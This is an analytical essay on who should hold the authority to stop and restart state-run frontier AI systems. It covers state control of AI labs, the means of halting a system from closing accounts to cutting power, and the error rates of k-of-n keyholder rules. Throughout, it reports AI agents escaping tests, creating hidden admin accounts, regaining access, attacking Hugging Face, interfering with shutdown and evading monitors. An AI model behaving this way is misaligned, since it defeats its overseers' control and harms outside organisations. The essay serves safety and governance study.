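# Who should hold the off-switch for a few state-run frontier AI systems

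## State-run frontier systems and the power to stop them

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the think tank Center for American Progress, reserves the term for general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a system can drop out of the category without changing. Each system is built around a trained model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called *model weights*. Whoever has the weights and enough computers can run a copy. The system also includes data centres, software, user accounts and often tools that let the model act on other computers. Private companies build these systems today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, and China has developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot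 AI.

A *state-run frontier system* is one that a government or its contractor operates, with the government deciding how to use it. Who sets the system's tasks matters more than who built it or owns it. An intelligence agency with its own copy on its own servers runs a frontier system, but a ministry with a few thousand chatbot subscriptions does not.

A regulator can order a private company to stop running an AI system, the company can sue, and each side has reasons to watch the other. When the state runs the system itself, the people who would give the order and the people who would obey it belong to one hierarchy, and the people at the top may be the ones who most want the system's output. Most existing law and most of the events of 2026 concern private systems, so they apply only in part to state-run ones. The technical means of stopping a model are the same whoever owns the servers,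 but the legal relationship changes because there is no separate company to give orders to.

### From reporting to ownership

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, describes how states take control of AI in stages, from visibility to conditional permission, then operational integration, and finally outright seizure.

In the lightest form of state involvement, a government only wants to know what companies are building. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), adds early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides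 which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress thinks that disclaimer has become less credible, because in late June OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back to a limited preview at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials agreed in July. In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

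A state becomes more involved when it uses AI heavily and has its own versions of the models. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described special versions of ChatGPT and Grok on a secure military platform that already offered Google's Gemini. A national security directive, summarised in Axios' *AI+ Government*, sets deadlines for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to secure, buy and deploy AI. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. That is probably the closest publicly known case to a state-run frontier system, although a private company built and still owns the model.

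Ownership is at the far end of state involvement, but it can take very different forms. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on the possibility in June. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a 5 percent government stake in each leading company. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 50 percent. A government with 5 percent of a company would collect dividends without controlling the servers, whereas an agency with a classified copy of a system and no shares could decide every day what that system does.

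As of early December 2026, the leading American labs are still private companies. Six firms made voluntary pledges in a White House accord in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord now has dates for safety teams, outside auditors and internal control standards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but none of those dated pledges gives the government the power to stop a model.

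China already has more ways to supervise private labs. Beijing shapes their work through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, procurement and the allocation of computing power, an approach the Cairo Review calls "state steering". It has less need to seize a lab because it can turn one into a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door". A takeover might also drive away the engineers who make the lab valuable.

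Later events fit that description fairly well. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) explained that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but the state would oversee any transfer of the underlying technology to servers abroad. Whatever the motive, this distinction matters for stopping a model, because Beijing can shut down an online service at home but not a copy on a foreign server. Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), took the proposal as a demonstration that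 Beijing could stop the technology from leaving if it wished.

Sources disagree about how close Chinese labs are to the state. In a joint report in November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) treated the open release of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in the country's military industry, while the committee's report has an annex on the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The committee's account should be read with the knowledge that it is describing a rival.

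The Cairo Review argues that "the key battleground is no longer ownership but authority", meaning custody of a system, control over its release and use, and the final say when people disagree. This is one analyst's reading, and the accompanying forecast of slow escalation may prove wrong, but the point about authority does not depend on the forecast. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates it. The company had put its Claude models into classified settings while refusing two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto. By September, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work elsewhere (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The supplier's refusal was a weak check because the customer could change suppliers, and a state that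 runs its own system does not face even that check.

### The case for state control and the case against

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the US government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without compensation. He treats this as a question of sovereignty. A few owners hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction, and he thinks the public should take it from them. Barnett and Scher (2025) are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe by default. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they say a US national project could impose safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, and they rate its risk of misuse as low. They still oppose it because they rate three other risks as high: losing control of the AI, war, and a harmful regime that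 nobody can later undo.

Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects to every form of state ownership, from full nationalisation to minority stakes. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and he expects competition, innovation and free speech to suffer. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. Leicht, in the essay *Locked Down* (August 2026), accepts that the security risks are real and expects governments to take control whatever critics say, but he fears that intelligence agencies and political appointees will end up with the power and that outside experts will no longer be able to correct mistakes. He cites an incident at OpenAI that two independent groups, Redwood Research and METR, were to evaluate, and thinks many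 people would feel much worse if an overconfident intelligence agency were doing the evaluation instead.

Neither camp says much about who would hold the off-switch once the state took control. State control would put the whole system under one authority, which could shut it down without going to court. It would also remove the company, which had the technical access to stop the system and sometimes had a reason to refuse an order.

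### Four powers inside one word

Several of the specialists who spoke to Hall for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, distrusted the image of a single lever that "off-switch" suggests. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred "an ecosystem of actions". Barnett and Scher use "off-switch" more broadly, for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development worldwide. When applied to one system controlled by one government, the term conflates four powers.

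*Cutting off users* means closing accounts or blocking network access. The model may keep running and may continue tasks it already has. Cutting off users is quick and easy to reverse, and it suits cases where some users are the problem. It does little about a model that is misbehaving by itself inside the data centre.

*Halting the running system* stops the computation. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that this is probably trivial at a local level: "You literally unplug a cable." He said it would be almost impossible to do worldwide, to copies in unknown places. A state that keeps one system in a few known buildings is closer to the local case, provided nobody has copied the weights. The harder part of the decision is the harm to whatever depends on the system at that moment, which could be great for a military user.

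*Deleting the weights* when no backup survives makes it impossible to restart that model and may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. If a backup survives, someone could still restart the model after the person who ordered the deletion believes it is gone. It makes sense to guard the power to delete more closely than the power to halt, since people can reverse a mistaken halt.

Discussions of kill switches tend to leave out the power to *allow a restart*. If inspectors can halt a system but a minister can turn it back on an hour later, the inspectors can only delay it. But if a restart needs the agreement of ten bodies, any halt could last for months, and the inspectors will hesitate to order one.

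*Stop authority* is the recognised power to order that a system slow down, pause or shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require private developers to maintain roughly these abilities. *Restart authority* is the recognised power to let a stopped system run again. Recognised power is different from practical ability, since a technician who can disconnect a system may have no authority to do so, and a judge who has the authority may not know how.

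A *keyholder* is a person or body whose consent counts toward a stop or a restart. Under a *k-of-n rule*, any k of the n keyholders are enough to act, such as two of three. A *two-person rule* requires at least two authorised people to take part in a dangerous act. The *default* is what happens to the system if nobody decides anything.

### Three reasons to stop, and who should hold the key

A state-run system may need to be stopped because it is acting against its operators. Leicht gives two examples from 2026: an OpenAI internal model broke out of a test, without instruction, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's systems launched cyberattacks from inside the UK AI Security Institute's test environments. Both cases involved privately built models, but a state system poses the same danger and might have stronger attack tools. In this situation, the government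 and the public both want the system stopped. The engineers and duty officers closest to the machine are the natural people to hold the off-switch, because they see the trouble first and can act in minutes. They need some protection from the system, which may be supplying the information they rely on.

In the second case, the system works perfectly and its operators misuse it. A governing party could use it against opponents, journalists or voters. The Center for American Progress describes a mild version, in which an administration secretly gives one party's national committee early access to the best models before an election and refuses the other. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian power grabs among the failures that a US national project would have to avoid. Because the danger now comes from the government, every keyholder who answers to it is suspect, including the engineers and duty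 officers who were the right choice in the first case. A useful keyholder must be outside the chain of command, such as a court, a legislature, perhaps another government, or staff with legal protection when they refuse an order. The power to restart the system matters even more here than the power to stop it, because a stop does little to constrain a leader who can reverse it.

An outsider might also take over the system, for example if a foreign service steals an operator's credentials or a criminal group finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's safeguards. The operators would want to stop the system, as they would if it turned on them, but the intruder may have their keys. The best keyholder is someone who can stop the system without using the compromised network, such as a security officer with physical access to the power supply. A foreign government could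 help guard against domestic misuse, but in this case it could be the intruder. If the intruder has stolen the model's weights, shutting down the state's copy won't stop the stolen one.

Keyholders will often not know which of these three reasons applies. Suppose a state's data centre begins attacking foreign networks. The model might have started the attack itself, an intruder might be directing it, or the defence ministry might have ordered it. The traffic could look much the same in each case, and the person best placed to explain it might be responsible for it. An arrangement that fits only one of the three reasons therefore depends on keyholders guessing the cause correctly.

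### How an arrangement fails

An arrangement can fail in two ways: the system keeps running when it should stop, or it stops when it should keep running. The other terms in the table describe how these failures can happen.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to stop | The system keeps running when someone should have stopped it. | An agency sees its model attacking outside computers and leaves it on because a military operation depends on it. |
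| Wrongful stop | Someone stops the system when it should have kept running. | A forged warning leads a duty officer to halt a system that is defending hospital networks. |
| Capture | Keyholders come to serve a person, a faction, a foreign state or the AI system itself instead of their mandate. | A president fills a review board with loyalists, who then approve every use the president wants. |
| Paralysis | Keyholders reach no decision in time, because they disagree, are out of reach or doubt their authority. | Two of three ministers are on aircraft when the alarm comes, and the third is unsure whether one signature is enough. |
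| Single point of failure | The loss or error of one person, device or site defeats the whole arrangement. | The only terminal that can send the stop command is in a building that has lost power. |
| Common cause | One event makes several keyholders fail together, so adding keyholders helps less than it seems. | Five keyholders rely on one monitoring feed, and a fault in the feed misleads all five. |

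An operator may fail to shut down an AI system even when nobody acts maliciously and the off-switch works. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives work against using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the operator at a competitive disadvantage. He was talking about AI systems in general, but a shutdown would hurt a government that has built its intelligence work or its defences around a single system at least as much as it would hurt a company.

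When keyholders cannot agree, the result depends on the system's default. If it runs until somebody stops it, their disagreement leaves a dangerous system running. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall chips with the opposite default, which work only while they receive a message from the authorities every minute. With those chips, the same disagreement could shut down a system that was doing nothing wrong.

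## What a stop order has to reach, and how fast

Proposals for an AI kill switch mostly address who may decide to use it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, object that this leaves out how to carry out the decision. They arrange the possible measures in six escalating steps, from watching the system to cutting its electricity, and list who would act at each step and why the attempt might fail. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, instead sorts the measures by level, from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. Each level has an "intervention owner", its term for whoever has technical control of the switch there. That may be neither the system's developer nor its owner, so a keyholder has to know whom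 to call to carry out a stop order.

### From the user's account to the power line

On the first rung of the Brown ladder, the developer and the organisation using the system only watch for trouble. Every later rung depends on one of them noticing it. They may miss it because nobody is watching closely or because the system hides what it is doing. According to Colgan and colleagues, tests suggest that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on other computers, may already be able to get around monitoring.

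Closing user accounts is the mildest way to carry out a stop order. The operator's administrators can do it from their desks, and it interrupts only the people they lock out. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of a commercial provider blocking a malicious user's internet address. An intruder who has stolen a second account can still get in after the first is closed.

Administrators at the developer or cloud provider can also revoke *credentials*, the passwords, tokens and digital keys that let an agent into other computers. Any other program that shares a revoked credential stops working too. Revoking the credentials that humans issued isn't enough if an agent holds others that no human knows about. OpenAI ran into this during the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which grew out of a test of hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders removed 22 administrator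 accounts that the models had created. Meanwhile, agents running on a different internal model had found key material that earlier agents left in storage and used it to become administrators again.

The developer or whoever manages the servers can shut down the running model, which stops all its tasks, including the harmless ones. Colgan and colleagues expect this to fail when copies are running on machines the developer does not control, but finding every copy is hard even on machines it does control. The research group METR counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family by 23 July. Six days later they found one more version running with little traffic and shut it down.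 In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

The data centre's operator can switch off the machines. In a colocation centre, which rents space to many customers, that may also cut off unrelated businesses. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order against an unwilling one takes time. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and feeds the firm false logs. The firm controls the adapted copy but sees nothing wrong, and the developer of the original model has no control over that copy.

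If the operator won't act, the authorities could try to make network companies cut the site off. The system would keep running, but it could no longer reach anything outside, and neither could other customers on the same lines. Many private companies carry traffic in and out of a large site, and missing one route can leave the system connected. The legal powers to compel these companies are untested, ill-suited to the purpose, or both.

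Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly measure. A utility or grid operator would have to do it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system this way, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". If a company refuses to act, they think the realistic option is to go to court, and that cutting the power is a weak backstop at best. They also concede that it is unlikely to work on a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

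The six rungs are not independent chances to stop a system. A capable system could deceive or pressure the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring they rely on, and break into the computers that would carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues therefore treat simultaneous failures as something an adversarial system would try to cause, whereas an ordinary risk analysis might treat them as a very unlikely coincidence.

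### Backup power

A lawful order to the utility to cut power might not stop the computers, because data centres have batteries and generators. According to Power Magazine, when the grid supply falters, a switch operates almost instantly, the batteries take over, the generators get a signal to start, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, where data centres are densely clustered, has had two very large events of this kind. On 10 July 2024, a lightning strike caused a fault on the transmission network. The fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US energy laboratory, but protective equipment at dozens of facilities treated it as an outage and switched to backup.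 The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, which operators had not anticipated, according to NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another line out of service, according to PJM, which runs the regional grid. More than 3,000 megawatts of demand moved to backup power, about 3 percent of the region's total.

On both days the data centres disconnected themselves from the grid, although nobody was trying to stop a computer. Their backup power systems worked as intended, and would presumably do the same if a utility cut the supply on purpose. To stop the servers, someone would also have to disable the batteries and generators on site, and anyone with that access could probably switch off the servers directly. Without it, the authorities would have to wait for the generators to run out of fuel.

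A sudden loss of demand also disturbs the grid. Uptime Institute's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026) reported voltage spikes on 22 July and a recovery that took more than ten minutes, though such events usually resolve in milliseconds. PJM found no effect on the reliability of the main power system, so "near miss" may be a little strong. Cutting off a single site would usually remove much less than 3,000 megawatts. The risk grows if officials cut off a whole cluster because they don't know where the system is running.

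### When the state owns the site

Colgan and colleagues wrote about private facilities, and some of the problems they describe don't arise when the government runs the system itself. They worry about finding the machines, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller and harder to see. A government ought to know where its own system is. It also controls access to the servers, so a minister or commander can order staff to switch them off without asking a court to compel a utility or a landlord. Both advantages shrink if a contractor hosts the system or several agencies keep their own copies, and neither applies to any copy that has escaped to private machines.

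The physical obstacles apply no matter who owns the building. Cutting power from outside is likely to be even less effective against military and intelligence sites, because they need to keep working through a blackout.

Secrecy makes trouble harder to notice. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first to make it public. It ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, Tom's Hardware reported, and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. If the attacker had been a classified system, the victim would not have known whom to call, and an agency that compared credentials with the victim would have been admitting that its system existed.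 Some agencies would contact the victim anyway, but few would do so within a day.

A system on a closed network has fewer routes to the outside, so there is less to disconnect. But the developer can't revoke its access from headquarters or send an urgent fix over the internet. Someone with a security clearance has to be in the building or get there. Isolated systems also still need software. OpenAI's test machines got theirs from Artifactory, an internal server meant to provide a controlled way to fetch packages without direct internet access, and the agents got out through it. A classified network needs some entrance for updates too, and its operators may watch that entrance less closely if they think of the whole network as sealed.

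Dependence is probably the worst of the three. OpenAI could stop its July tests without harming any customer. But if an air defence command uses a model to sort radar tracks, or a ministry uses one to pay benefits, stopping the model also stops that work. Officials who depend on the model will therefore ask for a little more evidence and time before anyone stops it.

### Slowing, restricting and falling back

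Some measures short of a full stop make that choice less stark. Eran Kahana, the Stanford researcher, told Hall that a kill switch is really a collection of actions, including ways to "safely degrade" a system. An operator can *throttle* a model by limiting how many requests it handles or how much computing power it gets. Throttling leaves the system useful for urgent work and gives investigators time, but the model can still do harm with the requests it handles. An operator can also disable one function, such as internet access or the ability to run code, and leave the rest alone.

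Commercial products already work at several of these scales. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described a product from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. The narrowest stop can be automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into acceptable and suspicious) to catch models that try to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

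Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. That is sensible, but it assumes officials understand the incident, which OpenAI did not fully do when it first responded in July. After agents had taken over the Artifactory server, responders fixed the faults they had found by removing a shared credential, blocking the vulnerable routes and rebuilding the server. The leaders of the response did not realise that the agents had also been using the server as a message board to share discoveries and ask one another for help. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. A keyholder who does not yet understand the agents' behaviour has good reason to stop more than seems necessary and then switch things back on one at a time.

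For a system that a government relies on, the most valuable measure may be a *fallback*, an earlier version of the model or some older way of doing the work, kept ready to take over. The government has to fund spare computing capacity in advance and have staff practise with the fallback often enough to trust it. An earlier version may have the same fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, a separate model, took part in the July attack alongside the internal prototype that drove most of it. When OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, it also stopped the models derived from it. A fallback should therefore be a less closely related model or, for the most critical work, procedures that people can carry out without a frontier model. These procedures will be slower and worse, but a commander who knows they exist can give the stop order earlier.

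Whoever stops the system should also save its weights and logs. OpenAI kept the prototype's weights but removed the copies from their original locations, and Fortune (2026) quoted the company's description of the model as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. Keeping the weights lets investigators question and test the model later. METR's planned review of separate incidents at Anthropic, for instance, included access to the models as well as the transcripts. However, someone could steal the saved copy.

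Logs matter at least as much. OpenAI's responders linked the company's agents to the Hugging Face attack through files they had preserved from an outside storage account the agents were using. Anthropic found its own incidents only because it had kept records of past tests. In a state-run system, the logs would also record what officials had asked the model to do. If the government was misusing the model, the people who controlled the logs would have a reason to get rid of them, so someone outside their chain of command should hold a copy.

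### How long it took in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show roughly how quickly people notice a problem and how quickly they then act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report supply most of the dates for OpenAI. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July and *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) in October. The October report describes how a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates.

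| Behaviour | Began | Noticed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents leave each other messages and reach the internet | 12 May (messages), 26 May (internet) | Around 26 May, by one internal team | No stop at the time |
| OpenAI agents take over the Artifactory server | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July, after the server had failed |
| OpenAI agents regain internet access and attack Hugging Face | 8 July; break-in from 11 July | 19 July | Tests from 19 July; the model family between 23 and 29 July |
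| Claude models break into three organisations during tests | April, for the earliest | 23 July | 23 July, when Anthropic halted all cyber tests |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October, when Anthropic had suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |

Detection usually took longer than stopping the tests. The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and the earliest of the three break-ins for at least twelve weeks. Anthropic started looking for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed its own. It reviewed 141,006 test runs but missed a case from January, which it found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Once Anthropic had suspicious transcripts, it stopped every cybersecurity test the same day. OpenAI likewise began stopping its tests on the day of the 19 July alert, eleven days after the agents regained internet access.

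The most important delay, however, probably came from a decision not to stop a test. On 27 June, one day after agents had taken over the server, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and it ran for another week, until the server broke down under the load. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks after the alert. Stopping the test might not have prevented the attack, since a later test could have gone the same way, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

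The May case is harder to classify because somebody detected the behaviour, but the knowledge did not reach anyone who would act on it. One team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it should not have, but the people who handled the July incident did not understand how significant this was. This could easily happen more often in a classified programme, where people share information only with those who need it.

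All of these were tests or internal tasks at private companies, and pausing them disrupted little. The same-day decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore close to a best case. Where armed forces depend on the system, deciding to stop it could well take longer than detecting the problem.

OpenAI has since changed what happens when its staff are unsure. Its monitors read the models' written reasoning and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the doubts of 27 June would have been a reason to stop, provided the alert had gone to the same teams. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would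 have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had by then studied this behaviour and improved its monitors' ability to detect it.

Refineries and chemical plants have long used automatic shutdown systems, which Feldgoise and colleagues offer as a precedent. A sensor measures something like pressure, and the process halts when the reading becomes dangerous. An AI monitor has to judge whether a long series of actions amounts to sabotage, which is much harder. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, Axios reported. Half of the attacks were never detected, and only eight were caught every time. An automatic stop that relied on this monitoring would have let half of the attacks continue, however quickly it stopped the others.

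## How the number of keyholders changes the risk of error

A government that does not trust one person with the off-switch can appoint several keyholders. Whether this reduces mistakes depends on how many of them must agree to stop the system. If any one of them can stop it, a real emergency will seldom go unanswered, but each new keyholder is one more person who might stop it without good reason. If all of them must agree, hasty stops become rare, but a single doubter can keep a dangerous system running.

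Engineers face the same choice, with the same basic arithmetic, over the sensors in automatic shutdown systems for refineries, and economists have studied it in committees that approve projects.

### The arithmetic of a k-of-n rule

Let p be the chance that a keyholder fails to act when the system should stop, and q the chance that a keyholder orders a stop when it should keep running. Suppose for now that all n keyholders have the same p and q and make mistakes independently.

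Under a k-of-n rule the system stops when at least k keyholders order it. In a real emergency each of them does so with probability 1 − p, and the rule fails if fewer than k do:

Failure to stop = the sum, for i from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(n − i)

On a false alarm, each orders a stop with probability q, and the rule goes wrong if k or more do:

Wrongful stop = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i)

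C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i keyholders out of n. If two of three keyholders must act to shut the system down, and each misses an emergency with probability p = 0.1, then all three miss it with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. Exactly one acts with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.027. The system keeps running in both cases, so the rule fails in 2.8 percent of emergencies.

The table uses p = 0.1 and q = 0.01. These inputs are illustrative and do not estimate how real officials behave.

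| Rule | Failure to stop | Wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 1% |
| One of two | 1% | 1.99% |
| Two of two | 19% | 0.01% |
| One of three | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Adding a second keyholder cuts failures to stop to a tenth but doubles wrongful stops if either keyholder can act alone. If both must act, failures to stop nearly double. Requiring any two of three keyholders to agree leads to fewer failures to stop and fewer wrongful stops than having a single keyholder.

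Industrial engineers write these rules as 1oo2 or 2oo3, for "one out of two" and "two out of three". The formulas for common rules in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, use equipment failure rates and repair times instead of a fixed p. In the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), the term for independent failures is three times as large for 2oo3 as for 1oo2, close to the table's ratio of 2.8 to 1. A worked example in the refining magazine PTQ (2024) starts with a single channel that fails to respond 1 percent of the time and shuts the plant down falsely once in a hundred years. With 2oo3, failures to respond drop to 0.04 percent and false shutdowns to about one in 3,300 years. But according to PTQ, 2oo3 is no better than 1oo2 at responding and no better than 2oo2 at avoiding false shutdowns.

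The table's two columns cover errors that happen on different occasions. A failure to stop can happen only in a real emergency, which may be very rare. If keyholders have to judge 100 false alarms a year, letting any one of three stop the system produces about three wrongful stops a year, while requiring two of three produces one roughly every 34 years.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a government with three keyholders raises the threshold for a stop from one to two. The outcome changes only when exactly one keyholder orders a stop, in which case the system now keeps running. In emergencies this happens 2.7 percent of the time, so failures to stop rise from 0.1 to 2.8 percent. In false alarms it happens 2.94 percent of the time, so wrongful stops fall from 2.97 to 0.03 percent. Any other increase in the threshold has the same kind of effect, because it blocks both justified and unjustified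 stops. So if the number and quality of keyholders stay the same, changing the threshold cannot lower both error rates.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988) derived this trade-off in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* for organisations that accept or reject projects. Adding members and adjusting the threshold can reduce both errors. With the same p and q, a three-of-five rule fails to stop 0.86 percent of the time and stops wrongly 0.001 percent of the time. In principle, a group can keep expanding and adjusting its threshold until it is almost never wrong. But Sah (1991) notes in *Fallibility in Human Organizations* that, under the theorem behind this idea, complete reliability takes an infinite number of components, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

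The best threshold depends on the stakes. In the model of Sah and Stiglitz, simple majority is best when the two kinds of individual error are equally likely and a project picked at random would break even. The worse the pool of projects, the more members should have to agree. For an off-switch, the pool of proposed stops is worse when most alarms are false or a wrongful stop does great harm. With the table's figures and 100 false alarms for every emergency, letting any one of three keyholders stop the system is better than requiring two only if a failure to stop does more than about 109 times the harm of a wrongful stop. A ratio that high seems plausible for a system that might break into other countries' networks and copy itself there, and much less so if an hour's outage would blind an air defence command.

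Sah and Stiglitz also compare committees with two other kinds of organisation. In a *polyarchy*, approval from any one unit is enough, as under a one-of-n rule. In a *hierarchy*, such as an ordinary chain of command, a proposal has to pass every level in turn, so the error rates are those of an n-of-n rule. If a duty officer has to convince a director, who has to convince a minister, and each of them misses a real emergency 10 percent of the time, the stop order fails to get through 27.1 percent of the time. But a hierarchy saves senior people's time. Out of 10,000 false alarms, the director would see about 100 and the minister one.

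### Why a restart can need more keys than a stop

When any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most mistaken judgement may decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this happens even if all the members want the common good and differ only in their estimates of what would serve it. The chance that at least one of n people acts wrongly is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same as the wrongful-stop rate for one of n. In one of their examples, if each person has about a 16 percent chance of misjudging a harmful initiative, the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about half. If q is 1 percent, it takes 69 keyholders to reach half.

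Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the action. A wrongful halt is usually reversible, so it is reasonable to let a few people order one. Restarting a system that is still dangerous may be much harder to undo, since the system could copy itself elsewhere before anyone stops it again.

In the industrial safety literature, *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains that if any M of N sensors can shut a plant down, the plant keeps running only if at least N − M + 1 of them don't signal a shutdown. This suggests that if any k of n keyholders can stop an AI system, n − k + 1 should have to agree to restart it. If one of three can stop it, all three must agree to restart it, and if two of three can stop it, two can restart it. With a lower restart threshold, one group could switch the system on and the remaining keyholders could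 immediately switch it off again, the sort of tug-of-war that Bostrom and colleagues warn about.

Suppose each of three keyholders independently overlooks a remaining danger 10 percent of the time. A dangerous system then gets restarted 27.1 percent of the time if any one of them can restart it, 2.8 percent if two must agree and 0.1 percent if all three must. Requiring unanimity makes this error least likely, but it gives every keyholder a veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one member's mistake can block a good decision, and use the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. For a system that hospitals or armed forces need, requiring two of the three keyholders to agree, both to stop it and to restart it, may be the better compromise.

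### When one cause defeats several keyholders

The assumption that keyholders err independently is the one most likely to be wrong. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Three keyholders who consulted them would all have received the same advice.

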